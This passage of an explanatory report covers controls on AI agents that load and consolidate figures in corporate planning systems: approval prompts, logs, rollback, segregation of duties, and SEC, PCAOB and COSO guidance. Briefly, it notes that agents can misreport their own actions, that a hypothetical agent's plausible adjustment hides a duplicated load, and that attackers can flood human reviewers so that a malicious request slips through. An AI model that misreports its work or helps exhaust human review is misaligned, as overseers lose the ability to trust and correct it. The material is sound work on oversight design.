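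If a planning system doesn't accept request numbers, the company can put a gateway in front of it that rejects repeated requests. But if the gateway's own connection to the system times out, the gateway won't have confirmation that the load arrived either. It should then check B's revenue in the cube. If B's cells were empty before, 45 means the load worked. Zero may mean that the load never arrived or is still running, so the gateway has to check that no load job is still running before it tries again.

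Neither the control total nor the request number would catch the missing label in the first consolidation example, where the group reports 105 instead of 100. If B's file records its sales to A as outside sales, B's revenue still matches the ledger, and the agent loads the file only once. To find the error, someone has to compare the 5 that A recorded as purchases from B with the 0 that B recorded as sales to A.

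### What the approver should see

Before approving B's load, a person should see which cells it affects, their old and new values, the effect on the consolidated figures, and where the new figures come from. Many prompts show much less. Glama says that Claude's desktop application shows users of the unofficial Anaplan server a tool's name and parameters before each call. If an agent repeated an import, the second prompt could look the same as the first. Users can choose "Allow for this chat" for tools they trust.

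*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. In 31 of these reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a prompt that shows only a rule's name, such as "Agg_AllData", doesn't show what the rule would do to the data.

The table shows what an approver could see for a load in replace mode. As in the earlier comparison of load modes, B starts with preliminary sales of 38 and other income of 2. A has no other income.

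| March actuals | Before | After | Source of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: outside sales | 38 | 40 | B's ledger file |
| B: sales to A | empty | 5 | B's ledger file |
| B: other income | 2 | empty | None; replace mode deletes the old value |
| Group: revenue | 98 | 100 | Consolidation of the draft |
| Group: revenue plus other income | 100 | 100 | Consolidation of the draft |

The last row doesn't change, so an approver who saw only the group's total income would not notice that the load deletes the 2.

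Some planning systems can already show part of this. Workday's *Create Scenarios* (2023) describes drafts that highlight changed data. Oracle's *Work with Scenarios* describes a "Show Changes" command and an Excel view with the draft next to the real figures. However, the totals in that view can be out of date. In one of Oracle's examples, a user changes Oregon's figure to 250, but the total for the West region shows 2,070 until a calculation is run and corrects it to 1,600. The system should therefore recalculate the draft before sending it for approval.

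For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed, and letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. A finance manager could then accept B's file but refuse the load mode. Amazon's Bedrock Agents already lets a person change an action's parameters before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

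### How carefully do people approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

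The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a controller might take more care with the company's results. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some probably rejected a plan because they disagreed with the approach, not because they saw a danger in it. But the difference suggests that a finance manager may give more thought to one month-end plan and one table of changed figures than to 40 separate calls.

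*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. In its example, a reviewer reads every request when there are five, but approves a malicious one along with the rest when there are hundreds. The paper is based on modelling, not tests of human reviewers, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits its argument. An attacker could exploit this limit by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests.

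### Approving every call or only some

A company can reduce the number of approval prompts by deciding in advance what happens to each class of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them.

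*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that permission rules set in advance by users gave less protection than approving every action. The 113 participants, who didn't work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another saw only the actions that an automated reviewer forwarded to them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

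| Result | Approve every action | Automated review first | Rules by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including set-up | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The third group did worse mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because Yan added people to the third group after the initial random assignment.

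A finance department can avoid much of this problem by setting the rules centrally and using "ask" sparingly. The rules also need to depend on a call's parameters, because the same load tool can write to a draft or to March's actual results, and only the second needs approval.

Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested limits based on the size of a change, but financial figures make such limits easy to define. The limit should add up increases and decreases without letting them cancel out. For example, the load in replace mode changes B's figures by 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, although the net change is 5. The limit should also apply to the total for a session, because an agent could otherwise make ten changes of 9 each under a limit of 10. Some changes, such as moving the current month, need approval whatever their size.

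### Reversing one load or restoring a backup

If a wrong change gets through, the team must either reverse it or restore a backup. Oracle's cloud planning products take a daily snapshot of an environment's data, forms, rules and other contents during maintenance. Oracle's *Backup Data Residency and Retention on OCI (Gen 2)* says the company keeps these snapshots for 60 days for live environments and 30 days for test environments.

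Suppose Oracle takes the snapshot at 2 a.m., the agent loads B's file twice at 10 a.m., and someone notices at 3 p.m. Restoring the snapshot removes the duplicate, but also everything colleagues have entered in the past 13 hours. According to Oracle's *Disaster Recovery Support*, changes made after the last snapshot are lost, so a company that relies on daily snapshots can lose up to 24 hours of work. The team can't restore only B's March figures, because Essbase data can be imported only with the full snapshot, according to Oracle's *Importing Snapshot to Restore Environment*.

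Reloading B's file in replace mode changes only B's March data. This is better when the team knows exactly what the agent changed and still has the correct figures. Oracle's *Managing Daily Backups* describes the daily backups as mainly for catastrophic failures.

The choice is harder if a rule has overwritten budget figures that exist nowhere else. The team could then restore the snapshot in a separate test environment, export the lost figures and load only those into the live cube. Anaplan Community's *How to roll back a production model to recover lost data* describes a similar plan, made after someone had deleted members from a list. Colleagues had since entered a few hundred new figures, so a contributor planned to go back to a point before the deletion, copy the lost data and then return to the current version.

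Anaplan's history lets administrators choose a restore point within the day, but models in deployed mode can only go back to a point after their last synchronisation. SAP's *Undo, Redo, and Revert Changes to Versions* says that users can undo changes to a draft only until they publish it. With Oracle's products, a team can take an extra snapshot at any time. If the team takes one just before an agent runs a large rule, and someone finds the mistake quickly, a restore would lose minutes of work instead of hours.

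### What the log should contain

To reverse a change, the team needs to know what the cells contained before it. Oracle's *Auditing Information Overview* lists what its consolidation product can record, including the user, action, date, old value and new value. The list also includes the rules that people run, with their prompt values, and the opening and closing of periods.

Oracle's *Auditing Overview* says that in FreeForm, Oracle's product for custom cubes, the audit log captures a changed cell value only if someone changes it in a data form. The log doesn't capture values changed by a business rule or a direct data load, the methods an agent is most likely to use. It can show that someone ran a rule, but not the figures that the rule replaced.

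Essbase's own data log is off by default and works with only one of the database's storage types, according to Oracle's *AUDITTRAIL*. Jedox's planning software records the cell, time, user, new value and operation for each change, according to the company's *Audit Information*. SAP's *Auditing Planning Data* describes a log with the old value, the new value and the difference. People can delete records from that log by hand, so a company should keep a copy that neither the agent nor its users can edit.

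The table compares these logs with what an investigator would need for B's load:

| Field | Example | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| User | The planner who asked for the load | Oracle, SAP, Jedox |
| Agent and model version | Month-end agent, Claude Fable 5.2 | None of the three |
| Request | "Load B's March file", number 0317 | None of the three |
| Parameters | File, month, scenario, replace mode | Oracle, for rule prompts |
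| Values before and after | Outside sales: 38, then 40 | Oracle and SAP; Jedox lists the new value |
| Approver | The controller, with the time of approval | Oracle, for its own approval process |

The log should record the model version because a provider may replace the model between two month-ends. If errors begin in April, staff should be able to tell from the log whether the company had started using a new model, rule or file format.

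Vendors' logs for agent connections could fill some of the gaps. Workday records every MCP tool call, but its set-up guide doesn't list the fields in each record. Oracle says its installable server logs every change, but the planning system's own log wouldn't show who made the request because the account is shared. A gateway between the agent and the planning system could put all these fields in one record, using the request number to link the approval to the job.

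The company also has to save some logs before they are deleted. Oracle keeps the process logs of its data-loading software for only seven days, so the details of a load on 2 April would be gone by the middle of the month. Audit rules may require the company to keep them much longer.

### Do the checks use up the time saved?

For some workflows, an agent is pointless if someone has to check everything it does. Suppose a group has 60 subsidiaries and loading each one's file by hand takes ten minutes, or ten hours in total. If a person spends eight minutes approving each of the agent's loads, the group saves only two hours.

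Code can compare all 60 totals with the ledger in seconds. If 54 loads match and stay within the size limit, the approver can review them together in, say, 15 minutes. The other six take eight minutes each, or 48 minutes in total. The whole review then takes about an hour, which saves the group nearly nine hours. The saving shrinks as more loads need individual review, so a company with unreliable source files should fix those files first.

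The amount of checking can follow the risk:

| Change | Checks |
|---|---|
| Any change in a draft scenario | Validation and logging; no approval until someone wants to commit it |
| Ledger load that matches its control totals and stays within the size limit | All automatic checks; one approval for the whole batch |
| Load that fails a total, deletes figures or exceeds the limit | Individual approval with the old and new values |
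| Rule that changes actual results, or a change of structure or current month | Individual approval and a snapshot beforehand |
| Deleting a cube, changing permissions or unlocking a period | No tool for the agent; a person does it |

A few quiet months of approvals are weak evidence that the agent is reliable enough to relax these limits. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may not reflect a stable preference, and an approver may just be tired. To test the approval step, the team could copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally put a doubled file into a draft scenario. If the approver accepts a revenue figure of 90 for company B, the team learns that the step isn't working without the mistake reaching the actual results.

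## What do internal-control and audit rules require when an agent changes the figures?

A company listed in the US has to show that its controls over financial reporting work, whether a person or an agent changes the figures. The SEC applies its existing rules to AI and has so far chosen not to write detailed new ones. Management and auditors may therefore need approvals, control totals and log entries as evidence that the controls work.

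### What management certifies and auditors test

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures that gives reasonable assurance that a company's published accounts are reliable. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes management responsible for these procedures.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and finance chief to sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. They confirm that, as far as they know, the report contains no material misstatement. They also confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in internal controls, and that the report discloses any change in the quarter that materially affected those controls. Having an agent load and consolidate the figures of 60 subsidiaries could be such a change.

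Section 404 requires management to assess the controls once a year. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor also gives an opinion on them. SEC rules set the size limit, so a company should check the current one.

The auditor tests both the design of a control and its operation. To test the design of the control total in the double-load example, the auditor confirms that the expected revenue of 45 comes from company B's ledger and not from the agent. To test its operation, the auditor picks several loads from the year and checks that the comparison ran and that someone resolved any difference.

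The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, defines a control as deficient when its design or operation doesn't allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time during their normal work. The deficiency is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or detected in time. Management can't call the company's controls effective if they have even one material weakness.

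Suppose the group has annual revenue of 1,200, an error of 12 would be material, and the double load adds 40 to revenue. If the control total catches the error before the results are published, the control has worked. If an analyst notices it by chance instead, the published figures are still correct, but the company may have a material weakness, because severity depends on the error that could have reached the published figures, even if none did.

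### When a forecast becomes an accounting matter

These rules cover consolidated actual results, because those become the published accounts, but not most budgets and forecasts. If an agent overwrites next year's travel budget, managers may make poor decisions, but last year's reported profit doesn't change.

The rules cover a forecast when accountants use it to make an estimate in the accounts. For example, a company may be able to deduct past losses from future taxable profits, but it can count the tax saving as a deferred tax asset only if it expects enough profit to use the losses.

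Another is an impairment test, which checks whether a business is still worth the amount at which the group records it. Suppose the group records B at 180, including goodwill of 50, which is the part of the purchase price that exceeded the value of B's identifiable net assets. The latest forecast has B generating cash of 16 a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, B is worth

16 / 0.10 = 160,

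so the group has to write off 20. If an agent copies an older forecast of 20 a year over the new one, B appears to be worth 200 and the write-off disappears. The agent has never touched an actual figure, but reported profit is 20 too high.

Such uses may be getting more common. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that AI is now used in the estimates and judgments that outside auditors review.

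A budget also matters when a control depends on it. Many finance teams look for errors by comparing actual results with the budget and investigating large differences. If an agent loads B's actual revenue of 90 into the budget as well, the comparison shows no difference. A company should therefore identify the forecasts and budgets that feed estimates or controls, and protect those versions as carefully as actuals.

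### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Management needs a recognised framework to assess its controls. Most companies use the one published in 2013 by COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), published in February, applies that framework to generative AI, including agents. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that this document is guidance, not a new framework or an update of the old one. A company may adapt the guidance but still has to meet the 2013 framework.

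COSO sorts AI by what it does, not by product. The table gives its eight capability types with examples from a planning system:

| COSO's capability type | Example in a planning system |
|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Read the figures in a subsidiary's PDF report |
| Data transformation and integration | Map B's accounts to the group's accounts |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match B's sales to A with A's purchases from B |
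| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Run the month-end steps |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Forecast next year's revenue |
| AI-powered monitoring and continuous review | Flag unusual balances |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Summarise a new accounting policy |
| Human–AI collaboration | Answer a planner's questions in a chat |

A month-end agent may combine most of these capabilities. KPMG advises companies to review the whole process as well as each capability, because errors can arise when data passes from one step to the next.

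COSO describes workflow orchestration as agents carrying out multi-step tasks "with minimal human input". Its finance example is an agent that pulls ledger data, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks and compiles a package for a person to review. COSO wants each such workflow to have a named steward, tests of unusual cases, and approval by more than one person before anyone changes its configuration. Staff should also be able to see why the agent sent a task to a particular person.

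These recommendations deal mostly with routing work, such as sending a file to the right reviewer, so they are less helpful for an agent that loads a file or runs an allocation rule. COSO's advice on transaction processing fits those actions better. COSO recommends having different people configure the agent and review its work, sending exceptions to a queue, and periodically repeating reconciliations by hand.

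COSO also gives the example of a reconciliation agent that posts an entry only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold. Validation is essential because models can be overconfident, as they were in the Argo-Bench forecasts. If an agent's confidence scores are similarly inflated, far more than 5% of the matches it accepts at a 95% threshold could be wrong.

COSO recommends treating models, prompts and connections to data sources like other controlled IT settings, with restricted access and documented approval of changes. It also recommends that human review be proportionate to the risk, and that reviewers treat an AI's output as a claim that needs evidence. If an agent states that B's revenue matches the ledger, a reviewer meets that standard by looking at the two figures, or at a comparison made by separate code.

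### One login for the preparer and the approver

Under segregation of duties, the person who prepares an entry may not also approve it. An agent can undermine this rule without anyone intending it.

Suppose the double load has left B with recorded sales to A of 10, while A has recorded purchases of 5. The group's controller has connected an agent under her own login and asks it to clear the difference. The agent assumes that a delivery is in transit and prepares an adjustment that adds 5 to A's purchases. The controller finds the explanation plausible and approves the entry.

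The adjustment has had no independent approval. The planning system lists the controller as both preparer and approver, and nobody else has looked at the entry. The entry also removed the difference that hinted at the double load, but the extra 40 of revenue remains. A dishonest controller could use the same arrangement deliberately by telling the agent to prepare an entry and then approving it herself.

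The repair starts with a separate login for the agent, which can prepare and submit entries but can't approve them. The system also has to record who asked for each entry, because an agent that follows the controller's request isn't an independent colleague:

| Who asks for the entry | Login that prepares it | Who approves it | Are the duties separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Controller's | Controller | No |
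| Controller | Agent's | Controller | No; the log shows two names, but one person made both decisions |
| Accountant | Agent's | Controller | Yes |
| Controller | Agent's | Finance director | Yes |

The last two arrangements work only if the approver can't change the agent's instructions. Otherwise the controller could tell the agent to treat every difference below 10 as a delivery in transit and then approve the resulting entries when an accountant asks for them. COSO therefore recommends that anyone who can configure an AI system should not have the authority to approve its output.

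A small finance team may not have enough people for this. It could ask someone outside the team, such as a board member with accounting experience, to review all the agent's adjustments each month. Auditors can take such a compensating control into account if it is precise enough to catch a material error.

### When the provider updates the model

General IT controls cover who can use a system, how people approve and test changes to it, and how it runs from day to day. Auditors rely on these controls when they test automated checks. If an auditor has tested code that compares totals, PCAOB standards may allow the auditor to rely on it the next year without repeating the whole test. The company has to show that the code hasn't changed and that its general IT controls still work.

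An agent doesn't fit this approach well because its provider can update the model without asking the customer, and even an unchanged model may respond differently to the same request. COSO's list of changes that can alter the risk includes changes to the model, prompts, data connections and safety filters. For a planning agent, the list should also include changes to its tools and their descriptions, its approval limits, and any second model that sometimes answers in place of the first.

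COSO says that companies should reassess the risk before such a change affects their operations, and suggests requiring vendors to give notice so that they have time to do so. Some providers let customers choose a fixed model version, which gives the finance team time to test the next one. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team noticed that a vendor's update had made its text recognition worse and went back to the earlier version within 24 hours. This works only while the vendor still offers the old version.

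The team should retest the tasks in which a wrong choice could cause a material error. On a copy of the cube, the new model could load a file after a lost reply, meet a locked period, or receive a file for the wrong month. The number of tests matters because a single success says little about an agent. If the agent made a mistake in 5% of loads, the chance of seeing no mistake in 60 independent tests would be

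0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Sixty loads without an error are reasonable evidence that the agent's error rate is below 5%, but similar evidence for a rate below 1% would take about 300. Few teams will want to run 300 tests after every update, which is a good reason not to make the agent's accuracy the main control.

### Evidence when a run can't be repeated

The amount of evidence a company needs about the model depends on whether management relies on it. COSO defines reliance as using an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. In its example, an AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting based only on the AI's output. COSO doesn't count it as reliance if a person repeats the match for all the entries or a sample of them and documents the result.

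COSO expects a company that relies on the AI to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that Anita Doutt, then an acting deputy chief accountant at the SEC, called the ability to retrace an AI's steps a key safeguard.

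An auditor can retrace the agent's steps even if the model wouldn't make the same choices again. Suppose an auditor examines B's March load the following February. If the company has kept the file, the recorded tool calls and a snapshot of the earlier data, the auditor can run those calls on a copy of the cube. The planning system should produce the same figures as before, because its calculations are deterministic. Giving the agent the same request again might not reproduce them, because the agent may call its tools in another order and the cube will have changed.

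This shows what the agent did, but not that it chose correctly. The auditor can check the choice by comparing the result with B's ledger, inspecting the approval and testing the code that validated the load. The agent's explanation is much weaker evidence, because agents can misreport what they did.

COSO lists further methods, including tests with prepared data, comparison with other models, continuous monitoring and independent reviews. Comparing two models helps less if both misinterpret the same ambiguous instruction. KPMG adds that the company must validate measures such as confidence scores and accuracy dashboards before they can serve as evidence.

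The records also have to last until the audit. Auditors may test a January load 13 months later, long after Oracle has deleted its process logs and an AI provider has deleted the prompts. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be sufficient. If the team asks only at year-end, it may be unable to reconstruct the first eleven months.

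When a company corrects a prompt to fix an agent's error, KPMG says management should also consider whether the error reveals a control deficiency. For example, if a new instruction stops the agent from loading files twice, someone still has to ask why the control total didn't catch the earlier duplicates.

### What regulators have said

The SEC made its most direct statement on 3 December 2026. Targeted News Service published the opening of the statement under the title *Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the president's efforts to rename the technology.

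According to a Chinese news summary, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that management remains responsible for the accounts and can't transfer that responsibility to a technology vendor. He called for more human review while a system's reliability is unproven. Companies may later check fewer outputs individually, but they must keep human oversight. That could allow a company to approve a batch of 54 matching loads together, provided it has evidence that the automatic checks work.

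SEC staff had signalled this approach in June. *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, by Ho, quotes Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, who said the technology was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance. He asked whether companies knew which of their outside suppliers used AI, and what assurance those suppliers gave about it. He was also concerned that employees at all levels can now build AI tools, whereas only a small group could change traditional financial systems. For example, a planner could connect an agent on her own computer to the consolidation cube.

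The PCAOB has been less specific about AI. According to CalCPA, a Californian accountants' association, its recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't cover AI specifically, and auditors have no formal safe harbour for using it. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reported that Christina Ho, a PCAOB board member, said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on technology. In July 2026 the PCAOB appointed a council to advise on modernising its inspections, with AI and automation as one of three focus areas, according to CAQ (2026), an audit industry group.

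Auditors are likely to ask about agents. Staff at the PCAOB, the audit regulator, talked with more than 250 audit committee chairs and reported that committees increasingly want their auditors' views on how AI affects financial reporting and controls (*2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs*, 2026). The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body for accountants, published a practice aid in October 2026 that advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI and to distinguish AI from ordinary automation, according to Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026).

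For financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the UK Corporate Governance Code makes boards responsible for declaring whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. A company may depart from the Code if it explains why, and the Code doesn't require the auditor to give a separate opinion on the controls. The declaration covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial reporting, so a budgeting agent outside the scope of Sarbanes-Oxley could still matter to a UK board. The Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the Code, mentions AI in its guidance as an area where a company may need material controls.

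Control failures involving AI may be hard to identify in company filings. Companies with ineffective controls often cite a lack of qualified accountants, poor segregation of duties or weak IT controls. A company could report an agent's mistake under any of these headings without mentioning AI.

COSO describes a failure at an unnamed company where an AI process recorded expected expenses based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly expense. The team found the omission by investigating unusual differences at month-end, but the close took longer and the company had to make an adjustment the following month. The company then added alerts for changed billing patterns and had a controller review the process's logic at every close. COSO doesn't say whether the company classified the failure as a deficiency or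 a material weakness.
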